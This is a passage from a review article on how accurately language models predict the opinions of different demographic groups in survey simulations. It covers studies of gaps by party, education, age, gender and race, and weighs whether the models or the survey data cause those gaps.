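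Gudiño-Rosero trained six models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma) on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from traits such as age, sex, education, location and political views. LLaMA-2 was the most accurate, predicting 77 percent of choices correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This part of the dissertation reprints a 2024 paper, and its models are old by current standards.

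All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants, whom the dissertation calls liberals, than for conservatives or centrists. The volunteers included more liberals than conservatives, which could have biased the training, so for this comparison Gudiño-Rosero retrained each model on equal numbers from each group. The gap remained after retraining.

The design also avoids the base-rate problem with F1 scores. When a model picks the right proposal from a pair, it also correctly rejects the other one, so precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are all equal. Liberal volunteers may still have been easier to predict because they agreed more with one another.

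*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's predicted distributions of answers to 84 policy questions with the real distributions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. It made this comparison for each of twenty groups, which combined five ideologies, two genders and two racial categories (white and non-white).

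The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini in two ways. In the first, it answered each question twenty times as a member of a group. It often gave the same answer all twenty times, so the simulated groups were far too uniform. In the second, it estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each option. These estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, so the researchers used them to analyse differences between groups.

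The table below shows how the errors for each ideological group differed from those for moderates, with race, gender, prompt and question content held constant. The error in the mean is a fraction of the answer scale, and overall fit is a version of the Wasserstein distance. Positive values in the last column mean the predictions overstated disagreement within the group more than they did for moderates. Each column has its own scale.

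| Group | Error in the mean | Error in overall fit | Excess spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | +0.065 | +0.016 | −0.016 |
| Conservative | +0.046 | +0.015 | +0.018 |
| Liberal | +0.008 | +0.003 | +0.032 |
| Very liberal | +0.013 | −0.002 | +0.027 |
| *Average over all predictions* | *0.147* | *0.090* | *0.046* |

GPT-4o-mini's error in predicting average opinion was larger for conservatives than for moderates, by 5 to 7 percent of the scale. The difference between liberals and moderates was about 1 percent. But the model exaggerated disagreement within groups most for liberals and least for the very conservative. The group it predicts worst therefore depends on whether a researcher is studying a group's average view or how divided the group is.

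### Education

In Huang and Lee's study, all three models made smaller errors on vaccine safety for people with more education. When the researchers controlled for the other traits, each additional year of schooling was associated with an error about 0.04 points smaller in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four years of college would correspond to an expected error 0.16 to 0.18 points smaller, which is much less than the difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On the oversight question, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly more accurate for people with more schooling.

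In Brazil, all six of Gudiño-Rosero's models predicted college-educated participants better than the rest, again after training on equal numbers from each group. The same gap appears in another country, on other questions and with older models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one survey. Verasight's errors also varied by education, from 7.6 to 9.6 percentage points, but less than they varied by party.

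Huang and Lee included family income, which often rises with education, in every profile. Once they held the other traits constant, they found no link between income and the size of the errors in any model.

### Age and gender

The results for age depend on the question, even within one study. On confidence in federal oversight, all three models Huang and Lee tested had their largest errors for people aged 56 and over. GPT-5.4-mini's error was 0.71 for this group, compared with 0.62 overall, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.57, compared with 0.52 overall. With the other traits held constant, each decade of age added 0.04 to 0.05 points to the errors of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no clear effect on Gemini 3 Flash's. On vaccine safety, age had no clear effect on the errors of any of the three models for the same respondents.

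The Brazilian data are similarly mixed. Mistral, Falcon and Gemma predicted the youngest quarter of participants more accurately than the oldest, but the other three models showed no reliable difference. The dissertation's closing chapter nevertheless describes accuracy as systematically higher for younger people.

Other studies also disagree about age. Huang and Lee cite Qu and Wang, whose simulations were more accurate for older people in the United States, and Abeliuk and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell with age, most clearly in Chile.

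Gender gaps are the least consistent. LLaMA-2, Mistral and Falcon predicted Brazilian women's opinions better than men's, LLaMA-3 and Gemma predicted men's better, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no reliable difference. All six models were tested on the same pool of volunteers, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to one sex being less predictable. The two American studies found almost no gender gap. Prediction errors in Huang and Lee's study were similar for women and men, and Gong and colleagues found no reliable difference in the mean, the spread or the overall fit.

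### Race

The evidence on race conflicts more sharply. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was about equally accurate for white and non-white groups in average opinion and overall fit. The only reliable racial difference they found was that the model exaggerated the spread of opinion more among white people than among non-white people.

Black adults were among the groups with especially large errors in Pew's test. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* reports an average error of 8 percentage points for demographic subgroups in Verasight's first test. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) later wrote in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* that subgroup errors in that test exceeded 10 points even for Trump's approval rating, a question on which models usually do well. Their 2026 report adds that predictions for Black and Hispanic respondents in Verasight's early work were off by about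 15 points on average. In the firm's newer test with GPT-5.4, errors by race were mostly in the high single digits, lower than the errors by party.

Two features of Gong and colleagues' design could hide such a gap. It groups Black, Hispanic, Asian and other respondents as "non-white", so an error in one direction for Black people can cancel an opposite error for Asian people. It also compares people with the same ideology, while the Pew and Verasight figures describe Black adults with their actual mix of ideologies. If a model's predictions misstate how ideology relates to opinion, a racial gap can appear in figures for all Black adults but disappear when people with the same ideology are compared.

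Huang and Lee's profiles did not include race, so their results can't show whether accuracy differs by race. In the early GPT-3 results on voting, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the measure.

### The gaps side by side

The studies use different scales, so the sizes below allow comparisons within a row but not between rows.

| Trait | Study and model | Survey | Metric | Better-predicted group | Size of gap |
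|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Huang and Lee, three models | General Social Survey, vaccine safety | Mean absolute error, scale points | Democrats, in all three | Errors for Republicans 1.4 to 2.7 times as large |
| Party | Morris and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Verasight interviews, 16 questions | Mean absolute error, percentage points | Independents | 10.4, against 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats |
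| Party | Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 | Election Studies, 2020 vote | Accuracy | Strong partisans | 97%, against 53% for pure independents |
| Ideology | Gudiño-Rosero, six models | Brazucracia, Brazil | Accuracy | Liberals, in all six | Shown only in a chart |
| Ideology | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Cooperative Election Study | Error in the mean, fraction of scale | Moderates, then liberals | 0.046 to 0.065 between moderates and conservatives |
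| Education | Huang and Lee, three models | General Social Survey, vaccine safety | Mean absolute error, scale points | More educated, clearly in two | About 0.04 per year of schooling |
| Education | Gudiño-Rosero, six models | Brazucracia, Brazil | Accuracy | College-educated, in all six | Shown only in a chart |
| Age | Huang and Lee, three models | General Social Survey, federal oversight | Mean absolute error, scale points | Under 56, in all three | 0.04 to 0.05 per decade in two models |
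| Age | Gudiño-Rosero, six models | Brazucracia, Brazil | Accuracy | Younger, in three | Shown only in a chart |
| Gender | Gudiño-Rosero, six models | Brazucracia, Brazil | Accuracy | Women in three, men in two | Shown only in a chart |
| Gender | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Cooperative Election Study | Error in the mean, fraction of scale | Neither | 0.001 |
| Race | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Cooperative Election Study | Error in the mean, fraction of scale | Neither | 0.004 |
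| Race | Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 | Election Studies, 2012 vote | Accuracy; Cohen's kappa | Black respondents by accuracy, white by kappa | 97% against 82%; 0.31 against 0.64 |

### Small groups and overlapping traits

Some of these gaps are estimated from very few people. For all 340 respondents, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.4-mini's average error on vaccine safety is 0.74 to 0.90. If errors vary as much within each group as in the whole sample, the interval for the 21 least educated respondents would be about four times as wide, roughly a third of a point in either direction. That margin is larger than the estimated effect of four years of college. The sample was also selective, since only 38 percent of eligible respondents completed the online follow-up survey that contained the two vaccine questions.

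The Brazilian study states its results too precisely, reporting LLaMA-2's accuracy with a margin of 0.14 percentage points. Half of the 8,719 choices would give a margin of about 1.3 points, even if every choice were an independent test. The reported margin probably describes the average of 100 random resamplings of the data, and more resampling shrinks that margin without adding any people to the study. If the significance tests also treat the resamplings as observations, they overstate the certainty of every gap. The agreement of all six models on ideology and education is better evidence than the very small p-values, although all six were tested on the same few hundred participants.

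The size of a gap can also depend on the prompt and on when the model is run. The party gaps in Huang and Lee's study come from a single prompt. When they rewrote it in the style of a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall error on vaccine safety fell by 0.13 points. GPT-5.4-mini's error with the original prompt fell from 0.82 in May 2026 to 0.74 in August, though the August figure was based on three replies per person instead of ten.

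These traits are also correlated. American college graduates lean Democratic, so a model that predicts Democrats well will tend to predict graduates well. Huang and Lee's regression separates the effect of education from that of party, and the education effect on vaccine safety remains in two of three models. Gudiño-Rosero balanced the training groups one trait at a time, which does not separate the traits' effects. If the liberal volunteers were more often college graduates, the gaps by ideology and education could partly be the same gap. Gong and colleagues separated ideology, race and gender from one another but did not include party, age or education, so their ideology gap may include the effects of all three.

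The effects of single traits on accuracy may not simply add up. Gong and colleagues tried to predict GPT-4o-mini's errors on held-out questions. They explained 31 percent of the variation in overall fit when they gave each trait and question feature a fixed effect, and 53 percent when they let these effects depend on one another. A model's accuracy for Black Republicans, for example, may differ from what its average accuracy for Black respondents and for Republicans would suggest.

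## The case that the models cause the gaps

Some researchers attribute the unequal accuracy to the language models themselves. They argue that a model learns a distorted picture of certain groups during training and reproduces it whenever someone asks the model to answer as a member of those groups. On this view, a better survey would measure the errors more precisely but would not reduce them. The distortion could come from the choice of training text, the way that text describes groups, the later tuning that makes a model helpful and polite, or filters that block some replies.

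### Whose writing the models learn from

The text used in pre-training, the first stage of training, comes largely from the internet, so people who write little online supply almost none of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, note that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet. When the training text contains little writing by a group, the model has to base its predictions for that group on what other people wrote.

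Companies then tune the model with human feedback. Hired workers write or rate replies, and further training makes the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. This gives a small workforce, which may not resemble the public, a large influence on the finished model.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They scored each match as one minus the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over all questions.

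When given no profile, the models that had only been pre-trained came closest to the opinions of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes and more education. These groups resemble the workers OpenAI described in its account of its tuning method, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

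These are default opinions, so they do not establish a subgroup gap. To test for one, Santurkar and colleagues steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group's identity as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend, and kept whichever prompt worked best on each question. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the target group. But the improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups that began with a poor match still had one afterwards, and none of the disparities disappeared.

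The evidence that tuning causes the gaps is mixed. AI21's tuned model resembled the untuned ones, and text-davinci-002, which was also tuned, had the smallest gap between groups after steering. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's production data and workforce are not public, so the resemblance to its workers is only suggestive. All nine models are now several generations old.

A shortage of training text should matter most for people with unusual combinations of traits. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study. The models' predictions depended heavily on the respondent's party and much less on other traits, and accuracy fell substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. One would expect this pattern if the training text often described typical Republicans and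 seldom described Black Republicans, although Black Republicans may also be harder to predict by any method.

### Text about a group and text by its members

More text about a group would not necessarily help if outsiders wrote it. Most online writing does not mention its author's identity. A blind person who posts about immigration seldom mentions being blind, so a model learns little from the post about what blind people think of immigration. When the words "a blind person" do appear, the writer is often a sighted person describing someone else. Wang and colleagues argue that a prompt containing an identity label therefore tends to produce an outsider's idea of the group, which they call misportrayal.

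The researchers needed two kinds of human answers for the test: what members of a group wrote about themselves, and what outsiders wrote when imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. Four models then answered the same open-ended questions from the perspective of each identity, 100 times per question. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

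The researchers compared the models' text with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity in wording, meaning or position on a five-point scale that summarised each answer. Using six measures on four models gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what it is like to be a member of that group in America. The models' text was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

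Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. Outsiders' imitations were the closer match in 32 of them for non-binary people, 27 each for Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4 took the role of a person with impaired vision and brought eyesight into a policy question, dwelling on being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border".

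White people's high score on the first question suggests that misportrayal does not simply follow social disadvantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so explicit mentions of it come disproportionately from others. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision get a similar result because outsiders often discuss them.

Changing the prompt provided some support for this mechanism. The researchers replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, reasoning that people's names often appear beside text they wrote. Replies for Black men and Black women usually moved closer to those groups' own answers, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. Names made less difference for White men and women. Misportrayal did not appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference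 to anyone's answers. The mechanism may therefore matter less for a multiple-choice survey question than for an essay about one's life.

### Why simulated groups look too uniform

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied replies than real members of each group, on every question and by nearly every measure. They call this flattening. In 100 replies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions on the summary scale. Model replies written from a non-binary perspective often described people ignoring one's pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who qualifies as non-binary.

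The researchers blame the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, because it rewards likely text. That explanation is incomplete. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70 percent of comparable writers agree with a statement and 30 percent disagree. If a model gives "agree" a probability of q, its expected loss is

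L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "agree" a probability of q = 0.7. It rises to 1.39 when the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.99. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence, and a model that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the variety in its training text.

Flattening must then have other sources. The text about a group may itself be one-sided, or the model may have learned it imperfectly. *Implicit bias in digital health* proposes one form of imperfect learning as a hypothesis for testing. Text on divisive issues may give a model a weaker signal than text on settled ones, and the model may amplify a view that is only slightly more common than the alternatives.

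Training on human feedback can cause the gaps more directly, because it changes what the model is rewarded for. If raters slightly prefer one reply, a model earns the highest rating by always giving that reply rather than by matching how often people hold each view. Developers can add penalties that limit this effect. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned this way, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. Its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it put approval of Joe Biden at 99 percent, while real Democrats were more divided.

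Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to test whether cautious tuning makes models' replies too uniform. Its developers had removed moralising replies from its tuning examples, but its replies were still too uniform. The model had been through other tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes less likely words more common. GPT-4 began to write nonsense at 1.4, and its replies still varied less than people's on three of four measures.

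### Refusals and filters

A model can also fail to answer as a member of a particular group. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, and some add filters that block certain content. If some identities trigger these safeguards more often than others, a silicon sample will be missing more of those groups' responses.

Content filters prevented Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) from testing Google's Gemini models as planned in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, so they used Google's smaller Gemma-3. On the question of when global warming would start to harm people in the United States, Gemma-3 gave usable answers for only 683 of 978 profiles. They attribute the missing answers to similar filters. The other five models each answered for at least 918.

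Of the proposed mechanisms, refusal has the least evidence. Kim and colleagues report missing answers by question and model, but not by the race or gender in the profile, so the missing answers may be spread evenly across groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models refused as few as 1 to 2 percent of multiple-choice questions, so refusals probably explain little of the gap in ordinary surveys.

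### Black Americans' opinions on climate change

Climate change is a useful test because many Americans who are concerned about it don't fit the stereotype. According to Brookings' *Black voters are more concerned about climate change than the national average*, most national surveys suggest that the typical climate-concerned voter is young, liberal, highly educated, wealthy and probably female. A model trained on text that repeats this stereotype might well underestimate Black Americans' concern.

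Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) found this error in *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against the 2017 and 2021 waves of Climate Change in the American Mind, a national survey. Given only demographic facts, the models predicted that nearly everyone believes global warming is happening, compared with about 73 percent of real adults. When the researchers also told the models how important people found the issue, how often they discussed it, and whether they knew of the scientific consensus, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 53 to 91 percent, depending on the question.

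Even this version of GPT-4 underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening, according to the team's summary of the study, George Mason University's *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (2024). An earlier version of the paper, Lee, Peng and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* (2023), also reports underestimates of Black Americans' worry about global warming.

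Kim and colleagues gave six models the profiles of 978 respondents from the December 2024 wave of the same survey. The profiles included age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and religiosity. Each model answered 20 questions about the causes and harms of global warming, how often the person heard about or discussed it, and what the government should do. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most concerned, and subtracted the respondent's answer from the model's.

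They then used regression to estimate how each trait related to concern among the respondents and in the models' predictions, with the other traits held constant:

| Group, and comparison group | Difference among respondents | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +0.043 | +0.021 |
| Black, compared with White | +0.025 | +0.055 |
| Hispanic, compared with White | +0.044 | +0.033 |
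| Very liberal, compared with moderate | +0.115 | +0.097 |
| Liberal, compared with moderate | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Conservative, compared with moderate | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Very conservative, compared with moderate | −0.177 | −0.254 |

The models predicted a difference in concern between women and men that was half the real one. They predicted more concern among women than men for White, Hispanic and Black respondents. This was right for White and Hispanic respondents, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The gender error for Black respondents differed from that for White respondents by 0.073 (standard error 0.023), which is unlikely to be due to chance. An audit that checked only race or only gender would miss this difference.

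Kim and colleagues describe their main result as compression, in which a model overestimates the concern of unconcerned groups and underestimates that of concerned ones. Most rows of the table fit this pattern, but the row for very conservative respondents does not. They were the least concerned group in reality, and the predicted gap between them and moderates was 44 percent too wide. The figures for Black respondents also show exaggeration.

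Here too, "underestimated" is relative, because the regression compares groups with one another. On 16 of the 20 questions, the models' average answer was higher than the respondents'. The models were nearly right on average about White respondents who were very conservative, with a raw error of only −0.011, but their predictions were too high for many other people.

Some of the most striking results come from very few respondents. The models underestimated very conservative Black men by 0.19 and overestimated very conservative Black women by 0.05, and the pattern was reversed for Hispanic men and women. The sample had 105 Black respondents, and 9 percent of all respondents were very conservative. If that share held among Black respondents, only about ten of them were very conservative, counting both men and women. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and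 they call the whole analysis exploratory.

### Why the two climate studies disagree

Lee and colleagues found that models underestimated Black Americans' concern, and Kim and colleagues found that they overestimated it relative to White Americans'. The studies differ in almost everything except the survey series:

| | Lee and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Survey waves | 2017 and 2021 | December 2024 |
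| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma-3 4B |
| Climate-related facts in the profile | None, or three | None |
| Questions | Beliefs and attitudes, such as whether warming is happening | 20, including many on policy |
| "Don't know" | Among the answers | Not offered to the models; respondents who chose it left out |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the direction of the error depends on the mix of men and women, because models underestimate Black men and overestimate Black women. This explanation is weak because both studies used nationally representative samples, which should contain similar shares of men and women. Kim and colleagues' own results also show overestimates for most Black subgroups.

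Their experiments with shorter prompts are more informative. When the profile gave only a person's race, the models underestimated Black respondents relative to White ones by 0.076. When it gave every trait except ideology, the difference was close to zero, at −0.02. With the full profile, the models overestimated Black respondents relative to White ones, by 0.030 with other traits held constant and by 0.148 in the researchers' comparison of prompts. So the same models can produce either error, depending on what else the prompt contains. But the shorter prompts used samples of 100 people, with perhaps eleven Black respondents in each, and nobody has run the newer models on the older study's prompts and questions. Supporters of the machine-bias thesis can read the reversal as a sign that the errors affect groups arbitrarily.

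### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen and colleagues, whose four models failed to beat a lookup table, also measured how strongly group membership determined the models' answers. They began with η² (eta-squared), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = between-group variation / (between-group variation + within-group variation)

It is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. Their stereotyping index is the difference between the simulated and the real value:

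Δη² = η² (model) − η² (people)

A positive index means that a trait is more closely tied to answers in the silicon sample than among real people. The largest example is confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' answers but up to 67 percent in the models'. Across seven political categories, the share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 percent. On whether women should take care of the home while men work, political views explain about 10 percent of the real variation and 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variation.

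The effect is smaller on most questions. When models had to give a single answer, the median index for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.08 on the General Social Survey and 0.11 on the World Values Survey. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.05 and 0.09, so greater capability did not reduce the problem. Cramér's V, a second measure that does not treat answer codes as numbers, gave a similar result.

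The small medians are weaker evidence than they look. Chen and colleagues calculated the real values from thousands of people but simulated only about 100 people per question. If 100 people fall into seven political categories at random, the average η² is about 6/99, or 0.06. This inflation is smaller for traits with fewer categories, such as sex, where it is about 0.01. It could explain part of a typical index, but not a value of 0.67.

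### Flattening and exaggeration together

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening. They use the word for the loss of differences between groups, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for the loss of differences within them. A model can flatten each group internally and exaggerate the differences between groups at the same time. Suppose two groups of equal size hold these views on a policy:

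| | Group 1 in favour | Group 2 in favour | Everyone in favour | Within-group variation | Between-group variation | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Silicon sample | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Each simulated group is far more united than its real counterpart, and the gap between the groups is 80 points instead of 20. Overall support is still exactly right, so a researcher who checked only the total would miss these errors.

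A model could produce this pattern even if it had learned the real figures for each group perfectly. If it always gave the more likely answer, the silicon sample would split 100 to 0. Some of the effect in single-answer tests may therefore come from the answer format. But the index stayed positive when the models gave a probability for every option, which allows for disagreement within a group. In that format, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median was 0.10 on both surveys.

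Flattening can also raise η² when the groups' averages do not move apart, because it shrinks the denominator, which is the total variance. In the climate study, the traits in the regression explained 23 percent of the variation in respondents' answers to a given question, but 38 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Yet the simulated differences between women and men, and between moderates and most other ideologies, were smaller than the real ones. On average, the models' answers had 28 percent less variance than the respondents'.

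### A test with a decision at stake

To find out whether these distortions would mislead someone, Chen and colleagues imagined a company or campaign choosing which demographic group to target. For each question and trait, they calculated p_g, the share of group g whose answers fall at the high end of the scale. The team would target the group with the highest share and judge how divided people are by the gap:

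gap = highest p_g − lowest p_g

They compared the choice and the gap based on simulated answers with those based on the real survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results with single answers were:

| | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median simulated gap, relative to the real one | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Wrong group targeted | 50% of cases | 72% of cases |

The researchers also counted simulated splits that hardly exist in reality, meaning the real gap was at most 10 points and the simulated gap at least 25. These made up 28 percent of cases on the World Values Survey for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 41 percent for other models. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the simulated gap was 74 points.

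Choosing wrongly in half of all cases is still better than guessing, since most of the traits divide people into more than two groups. These errors also matter little when the groups barely differ. Small simulated samples can exaggerate the gap itself, because the distance between the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates is too large on average. But a 74-point gap on a question where people hardly differ is hard to explain that way, and a campaign that acted on it would divide the public into groups whose opinions are nearly the same.

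### Does a wrong average point to the model?

An error in a group's predicted average isn't enough to identify the cause. The profile might omit relevant information, or the survey might be wrong. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues for the first explanation in the steering experiments by Santurkar and colleagues, which it says had limited success because demographic traits alone are often too little to capture people's opinions.

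Missing facts explain some errors better than others. For any group,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If people with identical profiles disagree, no model can predict all of their answers from the profile, so the variance term cannot reach zero. The average error still can, because a model that predicted the average answer for each profile would be wrong about many individuals, but its errors would cancel out across the group. A lack of detail in the profiles can therefore explain why a model fails to distinguish between two Black women, but not why it misjudges the average concern of Black women.

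The survey could still be at fault, since it may reach an unrepresentative part of a group, or the group's members may hide their views. One way to examine this is to keep the survey answers fixed and change the model or the prompt. In the climate study, Llama-3 overestimated conservatives' concern relative to moderates' by 0.075, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 0.027. Both models predicted the same respondents' answers, so the difference of about 0.10 must come from the models or from how they respond to the prompt. Shor and colleagues changed only the order in which the prompt listed a respondent's traits, and some estimates of public opinion moved by ten points or more. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10 percent of the two Claude models' predictions on the General Social Survey changed, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they ran the same prompt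 again.

This reasoning applies only to the part of an error that varies between models or prompts. All six models in the climate study underestimated women's concern relative to men's. Kim and colleagues regard this agreement as a sign of a systematic feature of training, and models trained on much the same internet text could well share a mistake. But a flaw in the survey would also produce an error that every model shares. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot determine whether the distortions come from the training data, the models' architecture or their scale. Distinguishing a shared model mistake from a survey flaw takes a different kind of evidence, such as the errors of a statistical comparator that was not trained on internet text.

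## The case that the gaps come from the survey data

Some groups' survey answers may be harder to predict than others' by any method. A few facts about people are less useful for predicting their answers when they hold unusual mixtures of opinions or would answer differently next week. On this view, a better language model would raise accuracy for everyone but leave much of the gap in place, and a statistical method that uses no internet text would show a similar gap.

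Kim and Lee found such a gap in the General Social Survey, and their study is the main evidence for this view.

### Predicting hidden answers

Kim and Lee used the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions, from 33 waves of the survey between 1972 and 2021. They reduced every answer to yes or no and trained their model ten times, each time hiding a different tenth of the data for testing. In one task they hid scattered answers. In another, which they call retrodiction, they hid everyone's answers to a question in a particular year. In the hardest task they hid all the answers to a question from every year.

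Their model represents each question, respondent and year as a list of 50 numbers:

- For the question, Alpaca-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, processes the wording, and a small trainable layer compresses the result.
- For the respondent, the numbers start out random. Training adjusts them until people with similar patterns of answers have similar numbers.
- For the year, the numbers also start out random, and years with similar answers end up close together.

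A small neural network combines the three lists and returns the probability that the person says yes. It can multiply the numbers together, so being conservative can affect an answer about vaccine mandates differently in a pandemic year. Alpaca's parameters stay fixed throughout.

The AUC was 0.868 for scattered answers, 0.862 for retrodiction and 0.701 for questions the model had never seen. In all three tasks, the model was less accurate for racial minorities than for white respondents, for people with less education and income than for those with more, and for independents than for strong partisans. In retrodiction, the AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for people without a high school degree, with race, age, income, party and other traits held constant. This means that when the model has to tell one of a person's "yes" answers from one of their "no" answers,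 it succeeds about three more times in a hundred for the graduate. The difference between the highest and lowest income brackets was 0.013.

Kim and Lee then compared these gaps with those of matrix factorization, a statistical method that makes no use of the wording of questions. It gives each person i and each question q a list of 50 numbers and predicts the answer by multiplying the lists together:

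predicted answer = u_i1 × v_q1 + u_i2 × v_q2 + … + u_i50 × v_q50

Training adjusts the numbers to reproduce the known answers as closely as possible. The table below shows the gaps in AUC for both methods, calculated from Kim and Lee's figures for each group. Those figures pool all of a group's answers without controlling for other traits, so the gaps differ slightly from the 0.028 above.

| Gap in AUC | Scattered answers, language model | Scattered answers, matrix factorization | Retrodiction, language model | Retrodiction, matrix factorization |
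|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Graduate degree minus no high school degree | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Highest minus lowest income | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Strong Republicans minus independents | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Strong Democrats minus independents | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 | −0.001 |

The language model beat matrix factorization by similar amounts in every group, with margins of 0.011 to 0.015 for scattered answers and 0.09 to 0.11 for retrodiction. Kim and Lee concluded that the gap in accuracy is "largely a property of the prediction problem itself".

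### How far the comparison reaches

The two methods have almost identical gaps for scattered answers. Matrix factorization cannot have picked up a prejudice from internet text, so its gaps must come from the survey or from the way it learns from the survey.

However, both methods learned from the same respondents, and white respondents outnumbered Black ones by almost six to one. A method trained to reduce its total error will mostly fit the patterns of the largest group. Kim and Lee suggest that the gap may arise because there are fewer training cases for marginalised groups or because opinions within those groups are less correlated. Interviewing more Black Americans would help with the first problem but not the second. Kim and Lee also acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effect of having few Black respondents in the survey from the effect of having few Black voices in the text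 that language models learn from.

The study also provides little evidence about stereotypes in prompted models. Alpaca processed only the wording of the questions. Kim and Lee left out race, age, gender and education because including them made no significant difference to accuracy, and kept only party and ideology. Without labels such as "a Black woman" in its input, their model could not produce the caricatures that can distort demographic prompting. They also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash full demographic profiles, but compared those models with their own on overall accuracy. The differences in the prompted models' accuracy between groups would be more relevant here.

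The retrodiction results fit less well with the conclusion that the gaps come from the survey data. The education gap is wider for the language model than for matrix factorization, and only the language model predicts strong Democrats more accurately than independents, so some of these gaps may come from the language model. This evidence is weak, though, because matrix factorization did poorly at retrodiction, with an AUC of about 0.73 for most groups, and may have been too inaccurate for everyone to show much difference between groups.

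Strong Republicans were slightly easier to predict than strong Democrats in both tasks and with both methods. This counts against explaining every gap by the survey data, because prompted models usually predict Republicans less accurately. If Republicans' answers were generally harder to predict, matrix factorization should also have predicted them less accurately. Kim and Lee's questions cover five decades and many subjects besides politics, so Republicans could still be harder to predict on particular issues, such as vaccines. But the survey data are a better explanation for the gaps by education and income than for the gap by party.

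### Noise, bias and variance

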